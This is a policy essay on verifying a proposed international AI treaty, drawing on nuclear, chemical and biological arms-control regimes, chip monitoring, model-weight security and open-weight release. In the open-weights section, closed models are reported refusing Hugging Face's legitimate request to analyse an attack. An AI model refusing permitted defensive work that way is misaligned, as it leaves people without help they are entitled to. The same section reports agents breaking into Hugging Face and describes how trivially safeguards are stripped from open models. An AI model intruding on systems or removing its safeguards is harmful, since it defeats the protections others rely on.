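One objection to all these reports is that they favour dishonest governments. A government that honestly declares a worrying laboratory invites questions and hostile propaganda, while one with a secret programme can avoid both by leaving it out of its declaration. The Soviet returns under the BWC support this objection. The main answer is to check whether declarations are true, but a legal duty to report helps a little even without such checks. If a defector reveals an undeclared laboratory, other states can show that the declaration was false without first proving what the laboratory was for.

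The treaty could also let a state read other parties' restricted reports only if it had filed its own. This would give secretive governments some reason to take part. The incentive would be weak if officials read other countries' reports as rarely as they do under the BWC.

Another objection is the amount of work declarations require. In a poll by the BWC's support unit, over half of the officials said they spent two weeks or more on their country's return. A small country may have one official for this and several other treaties, often with no legal power to demand information from other ministries. An AI declaration would add questions about software that the official's government may not understand.

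Graded duties would remove most of this burden. A state with no nuclear weapons, covered models, relevant laboratories or autonomous weapons could send one signed page saying it has nothing to declare. The duties should depend on what is in the country rather than on its wealth, because a developer could otherwise avoid them by moving its servers to a small state. States with more to report could start with the parts they can complete. Japan has promoted this approach for BWC returns, and delegates who supported it in 2025 wanted it to be a transition to full returns (CBW Events, 2025).

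Technical help seems to lead more states to submit returns. Between 2022 and August 2025, the BWC's support unit ran 55 training events for 1,888 people. The number of parties that had never submitted a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. The unit's head credited this outreach and greater interest from governments, but warned that the gains could be lost because voluntary donations had paid for most of the outreach. An AI treaty should therefore fund training from its regular budget.

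It is less clear how many of the states that still don't report would do so if their officials were trained. Smith and colleagues attribute poor reporting mainly to limited capacity rather than political resistance, but the support unit had heard little from those states about their reasons. Where the official cannot make other ministries answer, the state needs a law that obliges them to, and the treaty could require one. Smith and colleagues also suggest that governments use AI to compare a draft return with earlier ones and flag contradictions. That could save a small office some time, as long as an official checks the result before the government signs the return.

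## Verification: checking that states keep the rules

Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether parties to a treaty keep their obligations. A treaty needs it because a government can leave things out of its declarations. In arms control, verification usually runs in a cycle. States declare what they have, an international agency or a rival state monitors them from a distance, and inspectors visit some of the sites. Analysts then compare the findings with the declarations, and somebody follows up any discrepancies.

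### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the checks known as safeguards. Parties to the NPT without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and report any changes. The agency installs cameras and uses seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Its inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers and compare the results with the operator's records. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because invisible particles of enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work.

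The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its visits around how fast a state could turn its material into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it uses a "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025).

In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities. It applied safeguards in 190 states that year and drew conclusions about 175 of them (IAEA, 2025). According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025. It no longer draws conclusions about some states that still have an old, simplified agreement limiting its checks.

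The IAEA's strongest conclusion is that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, including any that the government might have failed to declare. The agency draws this "broader conclusion" only for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The European Union's diplomatic service counts 75 states with this conclusion and another 63 still under evaluation. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA reaches conclusions only about material in selected facilities, so safeguards do not show how these states run their arsenals.

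Iraq was the main reason for the Additional Protocol. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site where they had been checking declared material for years.

If a state cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force its way in. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to weapons grade. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025), but they had not regained full access. That five-month gap is long, because the agency aims to detect a loss of material within one month.

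### Chemical inspections

Under the CWC, states declare their chemical weapons, former weapons factories, and civilian plants that work with listed chemicals or make large quantities of certain others. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of the declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, until it ended in July 2023. Most of their routine work is now in civilian industry. Before the pandemic, they typically made 241 industry inspections a year and were entitled to visit nearly 5,000 sites. They compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and can take samples. OPCW staff ask the government to explain any discrepancy and can take unresolved cases to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.

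Any party may also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another party's territory. The host cannot refuse, and the council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Once the team has reached the country, the host has up to 108 hours to let it into the site, and may use managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

No party has requested a challenge inspection since the CWC entered into force in 1997. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may have revealed what its intelligence services know. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own. Members relied on other kinds of mission even in the case of Syria, whose declaration OPCW experts repeatedly found incomplete.

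The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. An AI treaty that copied this right should add a less hostile option, such as a visit that the secretariat can request without any state making an accusation. It would also need to shorten the 108-hour delay before inspectors get access, because a laboratory can delete an AI model in minutes, while a factory would have trouble removing every trace of a nerve agent in 108 hours.

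### New START

Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, the two states checked each other without an international agency. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and gave each state seven years to reduce its forces to 1,550 deployed warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. They exchanged detailed figures twice a year and notified each other when they moved or destroyed a missile. Each also watched the other's bases by satellite, and the treaty forbade them to obstruct this monitoring.

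Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. An American team would arrive at a Russian missile base at short notice, and the Russians would declare how many warheads each missile carried. The Americans would then pick a missile and count the objects on its front end, which the Russians had covered to hide their design. A joint commission dealt with disputes.

Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to allow them in August 2022, during its war against Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. Satellites can still photograph a missile silo, but they can't count the warheads on the missile inside.

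Inspectors have also told similar weapons apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. An earlier treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors distinguished the two by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

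The BWC has no inspectors. Its largest known violation was a Soviet weapons program run partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed drugs and vaccines. The Soviet government set up Biopreparat within about two years of signing the treaty in 1972. Together with military laboratories, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

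In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause but had no right to inspect the plant. Under the BWC it could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Much firmer evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

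Inspections might have helped, even though the institutes had a plausible peaceful purpose. An American and British team visited four of them in January 1991. Their hosts had prepared for the visit, but the team still saw equipment that made little sense for medicine, including a chamber for explosive tests. This was good reason for suspicion, but not proof. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the next year.

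In 1995 the BWC's parties began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance with the treaty. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have visited some of them, and any party could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. The talks stopped because they required consensus.

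The concern about commercial secrets is stronger in biology than in chemistry. A drug company's most valuable secret may be the strain of microbe that makes its product, and an inspector who took a few living cells could grow more. Supporters of the protocol replied that the chemical industry was already subject to inspections, and that the rules could limit sampling and let companies cover sensitive equipment. But each of these limits also makes it easier to hide a weapon. The American objections to the draft had some merit on both points, but rejecting it left the BWC with no verification system, and the United States offered no other binding one.

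### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised many diplomats because the United States had been reluctant to discuss verification since 2001. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the idea. It was already planning a pilot project that would use AI to look for signs of illicit work. Several analysts, including Fluegel (2025), outlined how the technology might help.

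Very little has followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The United States submitted no paper on it to the BWC's working group that December, but American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed possible uses of AI, such as helping governments complete their annual returns, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would establish that such a tool worked, the speakers avoided the question.

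The United States and Germany held another event in Geneva on 19 August 2026. According to the programme published by UNODA, "near-term, practical applications" for carrying out the BWC would come first, and more ambitious ones would follow once AI models had matured and better data were available. That order is sensible, but it means the verification system is still only a goal.

Formal talks have hardly begun to discuss how verification would work. The BWC's working group, which decides by consensus, has drafted a report recommending that the 2027 review conference create another group for compliance and verification. In February 2026, CBW Events found clear agreement on creating the new group but disagreement over what it should discuss. The United States wanted it to look only at Articles I and II, which contain the ban on biological weapons and the duty to destroy existing ones. Many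 other delegations wanted a wider scope, and some also wanted to verify the promises of cooperation in Article X.

The parties also disagree about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which they agreed on in 2022 to keep their options open. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States raised questions about "legally-binding" at the August session. Some states argue that no voluntary verification system can be effective.

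By the end of that session, the delegations had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the report, by the secretariat's count. None of this is final until they accept the whole text, and Iran and Russia had both raised objections in recent sessions. At the start of December 2026, the group had five working days left. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events, individual delegates wondered whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events itself called the Geneva Protocol of 1925 the obvious choice.

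Even success in December would only lead to more talks, starting in 2027 at the earliest. A biotechnology protocol to an AI treaty would therefore have no biological inspectorate to build on.

### Random visits and AI alarms

Inspectors cannot visit every laboratory, so the chance of finding a violation depends heavily on how they choose. Suppose the parties to an AI treaty have declared 200 laboratories, of which four are in breach. Inspectors visit 20 at random, and their tests never fail. The first of the four escapes a visit with a probability of 180 in 200, because 180 laboratories get no visit. If it escapes, 179 unvisited places remain among the other 199, and so on. The chance that all four escape is:

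(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65

The inspectors therefore have about a 35% chance of finding at least one violation. They would have to visit 87 laboratories to raise that chance to 90%. If their tests detected a violation only half the time, 20 visits would give them about a 19% chance.

Repeating inspections each year raises the chance of detection. If inspectors draw a new random sample of 20 laboratories each year and the same four stay in breach, the chance of catching at least one over five years is about 88%, again assuming perfect tests. A government planning a long programme would have to take that risk seriously. But the calculation covers only declared sites, and visits to these will never find a weapons laboratory that the government left off the list.

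If analysts could narrow the 200 laboratories down to 50 suspicious ones that included all four violators, 20 visits would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one violator, the same as five years of random visits. An AI screening tool might help analysts narrow the list.

Suppose such a tool examines publications, purchases and shipping records for 10,000 laboratories, of which 10 are in breach. It has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags nine of every ten violators, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it clears 99 of every 100 innocent laboratories. It flags nine of the 10 violators. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 innocent laboratories, or about 100. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

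9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.08

About 92% of the alarms are false, even though the tool sounds very accurate, because innocent laboratories outnumber guilty ones by 999 to one. An alarm is therefore weak evidence against a particular laboratory, but an excellent guide to where to look. Inspectors who visited all 109 flagged laboratories would reach nine of the 10 violators, while 109 laboratories picked at random would probably include none.

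A treaty should therefore let an AI alarm lead to a question or a routine visit, but require other evidence before finding a violation. Otherwise, about 100 innocent laboratories would face an accusation, and their governments would soon stop supplying data.

The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. Developers would need examples of real violations to train and test the tool, but few biological weapons programmes are well documented. A tool trained on the Soviet programme might flag large fermenters and miss a small laboratory with a good protein-design model. A state that knew what the tool flagged could also change its purchases to avoid detection.

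### How AI differs from missiles and chemicals

The older systems mostly depend on physical measurements that experts from both sides can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods are not yet reliable enough for rival experts to accept the results as conclusive.

Software is easy to copy, so inspectors who watch a laboratory delete a model can't rule out other copies, whereas those who watch a state cut up a missile know that missile is gone. The influenza vaccine model with one billion parameters, described earlier, would occupy about two gigabytes if each parameter took up two bytes, so it would fit on a cheap memory stick. Inspectors could check that a declared copy was well guarded, but they could never certify that it was the only one.

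The same model can serve both lawful and harmful purposes, so inspectors could not tell from its weights alone whether a laboratory was in breach. They would learn more from records of what users asked the model to do, if the laboratory kept complete records and was willing to show them. Inspectors of biological sites have a similar problem with fermenters, but a fermenter stays in one place and may hold traces of what it last contained.

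A software update can change a weapon's autonomy. Suppose inspectors examine a drone that can attack only after an officer approves the target. They could record a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. If it matched the fingerprint of the version government lawyers had reviewed, the inspectors would know that this drone complied on that day. But the army could load a different version an hour after they left, and the drone would look the same from outside. Inspectors could count drones as they count missiles, but the count would not show which drones could attack without approval.

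Fujimoto and Benz repeat two further differences between nuclear weapons and AI from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI, and AI changes much faster than negotiators work. The role of companies is probably less of an obstacle than the speed of change, since the IAEA and the OPCW already inspect private plants. Speed is more serious because inspectors' tests could be designed for models that are no longer in use. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and see confidence-building measures as a possible earlier step.

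### Monitoring chips and data centres

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of expensive chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways of using these physical requirements to check compliance. The study draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and it covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

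Three of the methods are technical:

- security features inside the chips, which record what they have computed;
- devices on the cables between chips, which copy the data passing through;
- power meters and other sensors, which measure how hard the chips are working.

The other three rely on people, through protected whistleblowing, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a chatbot for three months on certain data, and that the chatbot passed a test for biological misuse. Devices on the cables have recorded samples of the training. Inspectors repeat parts of the work on a small set of computers that both sides trust, and check that they get the same results. They also compare the data centre's electricity use with what the declared work should have needed. A large unexplained surplus suggests the chips were also doing something else. The inspectors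 can then repeat the misuse test on the finished model, knowing that it is the one the company declared.

If all this worked, inspectors could confirm that a company had told the truth about its large models without getting a copy of them. Baker and colleagues think that several methods together could give states real confidence, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until research advances. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Security features in chips also pose a political problem, because China would have to trust features designed by American companies, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones. The methods that rely on people are available now, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Whistleblowers in a dictatorship also take an enormous risk.

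To find hidden data centres, inspectors would have to rely mainly on intelligence, tips from staff and records of chip sales, supplemented by satellite images. Large centres are hard to conceal, but chips spread across many small ones might escape notice.

Chip monitoring has much less to offer for small biological models. The influenza vaccine model needed 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. A high-end AI chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, so a single chip would need:

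1.8 × 10²¹ / 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 52 days

One server with eight chips could train the vaccine model in a week. Two thousand chips running for two months, a project near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues have in mind, would do more than 2,000 times as much computing. A monitoring system sensitive enough to detect the vaccine model's training would have to cover nearly every university and drug company with a modern server. It would be expensive and intrusive, and it still could not distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project.

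A drone that searches for radars is even harder to monitor, because its software runs on a small computer inside the drone rather than in a data centre. An army might train the software in a large data centre, but it could just as well adapt an existing model on a few machines. A program that recommends targets is also hard to monitor once the army has a copy on its own servers.

Monitoring also cannot show that a rule is the right one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a test may not measure the danger even if its result is perfectly verified. This is a serious concern in biology, where computer tests have poorly predicted what people can do in a laboratory.

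### Which duties inspectors could check

Some duties are easier to verify because the evidence lies outside the computer. An inspector can pose as a customer and order a harmless stretch of DNA that a supplier's screening software ought to flag. If the supplier ships it without asking any questions, it has failed the test. After a disputed drone strike, investigators could compare the place and time of the attack with the limits the commander recorded, provided the army kept the records and released them.

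Treaty duties that apply inside nuclear command posts would be very hard to verify. No nuclear power would let foreigners watch its officers assess a missile warning, and a visit on a quiet day would show little about what happens in a crisis.

In the table, "checkable now" means that methods already exist and would work if the parties accepted them. "Partly checkable" means that inspectors could get useful evidence but could miss a serious violation.

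| Field | Checkable now | Partly checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | The state has published a policy on AI | An air gap separates launch systems from warning software, at sites that the host opens | A human judges every warning; AI does not choose targets |
| Acquiring nuclear or chemical weapons | Declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use; chemical plants match their declarations | The state has no undeclared weapons programme | Nobody uses a private copy of a model to design toxic chemicals |
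| Biotechnology | DNA suppliers screen their orders | Developers test very large models before release; laboratories declare their work on dangerous pathogens | Nobody trains or keeps an undeclared small biological model |
| Warfare | The state has a procedure for reviewing new weapons | A drone runs the reviewed software on the day of the inspection; an army kept to its limits in a particular strike | No later update makes a weapon more autonomous; officers really examine the evidence for each proposed target |

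## Protecting dangerous models, data and military secrets

A treaty on AI would need two security standards. Developers would have to keep dangerous models and data away from thieves and unvetted users. Inspectors would have to work without exposing lawful military and commercial secrets. These standards can conflict, because every inspector who enters a data centre is another person who could steal from it.

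### Security levels for model weights

The usual scale comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It covers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company of one co-author. The report defines five levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
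| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out what security level 5 would require. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. Developers would keep the model weights in an enclave inside a network with no outside connections, and two people would have to authorise any critical operation. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other defence failed.

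How much this limit helps depends on the size of the model. Suppose the enclave lets out 10 kilobytes per second. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take more than six years to leak:

2 × 10¹² / 10⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds

The influenza vaccine model, with its one billion parameters, would be gone in a little over two days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that strong security would also help inspectors, because if a model's weights can't leave a data centre, those watching the data centre can monitor everything the model does. For large models at least, this would partly answer the objection that software is too easy to copy.

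Level 5 is still a plan. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, but are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes an American national programme to reach it.

It would not be sensible for a treaty to demand level 5 from everyone with a dangerous model. The influenza company could not afford it, and a state capable of the attacks level 5 is meant to stop could probably train its own biological model anyway. A biotechnology protocol mainly needs to stop theft by criminals, terrorists and insiders, so level 3 looks like a reasonable minimum. The most capable general models should have stronger protection, but their developers' governments already have strong reasons to guard them against rivals.

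Know-how is harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques behind AI models and finds 44 methods of attack. Some of these secrets can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A treaty should probably not cover them, since controlling what researchers tell each other would badly damage ordinary science.

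### Checked users and hazardous data

Someone who wants to misuse a model may not need to steal it if the developer will sell them access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them certain advanced capabilities, according to a September 2026 article in *The Irish Times*. Each company sets its own criteria, but the biotechnology protocol would apply common ones.

Hazardous biological data could have levels of access too, roughly as archives of human genetic data already do. Some records in those archives are public, while for others a scientist has to apply and a committee checks the purpose. For the most sensitive collections, the scientist may have to do the analysis on the archive's computers. An archive of pathogen data could use the same levels and keep the strictest for the few especially dangerous results mentioned earlier.

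A developer might train a model on the archive's computers and then take the model away. The model would contain some of the data's information, so the treaty should protect the model at least as strictly as the data. An archive can do little to stop a researcher from leaving with a result that fits in one sentence, because the researcher can remember it.

### Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires states to keep WMD out of private hands. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's black market in nuclear technology. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including Israel, which has joined none of the three main WMD treaties.

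Under the resolution, governments must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against anyone who tries, and they must account for "related materials", guard them and control their export.

A cult that used an AI model to make a nerve agent would therefore break laws that every state should have. It is less clear whether a state must guard the model. Related materials include technology that someone could use to design these weapons, but only if relevant treaties or arrangements cover it or a state has put it on a national control list. Most AI models are not on any such list.

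Parties to an AI treaty could agree to list the most dangerous AI models. They might also argue that once a treaty covers these models, Resolution 1540 obliges all UN members to control them, including those that never joined the treaty. States outside the treaty would certainly dispute this, and the Security Council's permanent members could block any attempt to settle the dispute. The resolution's committee collects national reports and helps states find assistance, but it does not carry out inspections.

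### Weights that nobody can recall

All these controls work only if somebody still controls the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this, because other people have copies on their own computers.

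Safeguards in open-weight models are easy to remove. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several of these models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of the leading models. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist tampering, but Guerra doubts they will ever fully succeed. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, searching the model-sharing site Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual word for models stripped of their refusals, returns more than 8,000 models.

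A rule that covered only closed models might not work for long. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make it seven or eight months. If a closed model first reached the danger threshold in January, an attacker who waited might be able to use an open model of similar ability in May, or in late summer if the longer estimate is right. Both estimates describe general ability, and the gap in biology could be shorter or longer.

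There is still a good case for open release. Researchers can examine and modify an open model, and a hospital or ministry can run one without sending its data to a foreign company. The June switch-off gave governments outside the United States a reason to want models that Washington can't turn off. The vaccine institute in Dakar could keep using an open model whatever happened to its supplier.

Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models rejected the company's request for help reverse-engineering the attack because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face used open models instead, CBS News reports. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely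 to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models and some of the letter's signatories sell the chips and servers on which people run open ones.

A general ban on open weights would give up most of these benefits to stop a small number of dangerous models. It would probably also keep China out of the treaty, because Chinese companies have embraced open release. A better rule would apply before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights. Evaluators would test the model with its safeguards removed and with extra training on pathogen data, since users can do both. If the model reached the threshold, the developer could offer it on its own servers but not publish the weights.

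Some developer will eventually ignore or evade such a rule. Governments could then treat a closed model as a warning and use the few months before its open equivalent appears to tighten DNA screening and other physical controls.

### Why inspections can make a state less safe

The other standard concerns what inspectors learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states refuse inspections that would make arms control possible. Both sides would be better off agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would produce, without the expense of the race. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

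Coe and Vaynman's answer is that inspectors who can detect cheating often learn other things too, such as where a base is weak. They model two states, one of which has promised not to build a weapon. In any period, a secret effort to build it succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. S is what the two sides save by keeping the deal, and therefore the most that the other state can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than after punishment, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out a small discount for time, the state keeps its promise if:

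(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The state loses the reward whether the other state catches it or it succeeds and reveals the weapon.

Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, τ must be at least a third. If the chance is 20%, τ must be at least 0.875. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

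The level of inspection, τ, also has an upper limit, because beyond some point the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If the minimum is above that limit, no level of inspection works and the states arm.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its WMD programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Many of the disputes were about Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was still hiding something.

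Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

The arms races in these cases, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but this share doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. People also still argue about Saddam's motives. In a 2026 book, Vaynman herself stresses a different factor, arguing that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals willing to risk an agreement.

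### Inspecting a targeting program

In the case of the program whose proposals an officer approves after 20 seconds, inspectors would want the records of each approval to find out whether officers really examine the evidence. These records would show which phones the army can intercept, how sharp its drone images are and perhaps whom it plans to strike next. An enemy that got them would change phones and move its people. The secrets are in the same file as the evidence inspectors need, so they are what Coe and Vaynman call "colocated".

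An army could change its targeting software in minutes, so inspectors would need to monitor it closely to detect violations, but the army could allow little monitoring without exposing military secrets. Coe and Vaynman did not study AI, but they expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for similar reasons. A company that sells DNA would be much easier to inspect because it is a civilian business with few military secrets. Inspections under a biotechnology protocol therefore look more realistic than inspections of targeting software.

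An easy improvement would be to have inspectors examine a random sample of approvals that are at least a year old, when the targets are no longer secret. The records might still reveal which sensors the army uses, so this delay alone would not be enough.

### Managed access

The CWC has the most detailed rules for protecting a host's secrets. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers and cover equipment. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, or have inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. The OPCW classifies confidential information and binds its staff to secrecy, and a special commission handles disputes over leaks.

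These rules have let inspectors work in commercial chemical plants for almost three decades. States have used managed access for challenge inspections only in exercises.

The permitted measure that lets the host log off its computers is a serious problem for AI. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the pipes and tanks, but in a data centre they could inspect only the hardware. An AI treaty would have to specify which records and tests the host can't withhold.

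Coe and Vaynman agree that international inspectors could in principle solve the problem by reporting only whether a state complied. But both sides have to trust the inspectors, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not.

### Devices that answer yes or no

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a narrower measurement can help. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. American negotiators later settled for access to one Soviet missile factory, where a sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman think this helped make the treaty possible, along with a Soviet reassessment of the downsides of inspections.

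Britain and Norway have since built a prototype that measures radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or a red light. No treaty inspectors have yet used such a device on a nuclear warhead. The host has to believe that the device transmits no data, and the inspectors have to believe that the host has not tampered with it.

An equivalent device for a targeting program could read the approval records and report only whether any officer had approved more than, say, 30 strikes in an hour. The treaty would have to fix the question, including the number, in advance. If inspectors could choose a new number each time, they could identify one value among 128 with seven yes-or-no answers, and so learn, for example, a drone's maximum search time to the nearest minute.

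Scher and Thiergart describe a version that uses secure areas on AI chips. These areas run only code that both sides have approved, and neither side sees the other's data. Inspectors could test a model without getting its weights. Nvidia's chips already have a basic form of this, but it may not withstand a determined state. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attack, which is a serious weakness when the state under inspection has the chip in its own building.

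A tamper-proof enclosure around the chip might help. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one type in under two years and fit it to existing chips, though they expected most verification methods to need years of research. If such a device could also shut chips down, whoever controlled it would have a lot of power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

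### Proofs about a computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets one side show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer would first publish a digital fingerprint of its model, which commits it to particular weights without disclosing them. Inspectors would then choose a test for the developer to run. The developer would produce a short file proving that the model with that fingerprint got a certain score. Inspectors could check the file on their own computer without trusting the developer's chips.

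In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo produced such proofs for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Each proof covered one run and took just under 15 minutes. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions would take about ten days, and longer for the largest models, which are many times bigger. Later methods are probably faster, but no arms control treaty has used one.

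An army could use the same technique on its targeting records. It would deposit a fingerprint of the records with the inspectors every day, and could later prove, without revealing any targets, that each approval had taken at least ten minutes. But the proof would still be mathematically valid if the software had logged ten minutes for every 20-second approval, so inspectors would also need evidence from outside the system, such as confidential interviews with the officers who gave the approvals.

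## Who answers for a violation

Suppose an army pays a drug company to design a nerve agent with an AI model, and soldiers use it on a village. The state has broken the CWC. The officers who ordered the attack have probably committed a war crime, and the company's chemists may have helped them commit it. The company may have broken the terms of its licence. If inspectors had visited its laboratory a month earlier and noticed nothing, the OPCW's members would want to know why.

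| Who answers | What others must prove | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Someone acting for the state broke one of its obligations; intent usually doesn't matter | Treaty bodies, other states, or a court the state has accepted | A duty to stop and repair the damage; loss of treaty rights; sanctions |
| Individual | The person committed or helped a crime, with the required intent and knowledge, beyond reasonable doubt | A national or international criminal court | Prison |
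| Company | It broke national law, for example a licence condition or a duty of care | A national regulator or court | Fines, damages, loss of the licence |
| Treaty body | Its officials exceeded their mandate or did their work badly | The member states | New instructions, budget cuts, dismissal |

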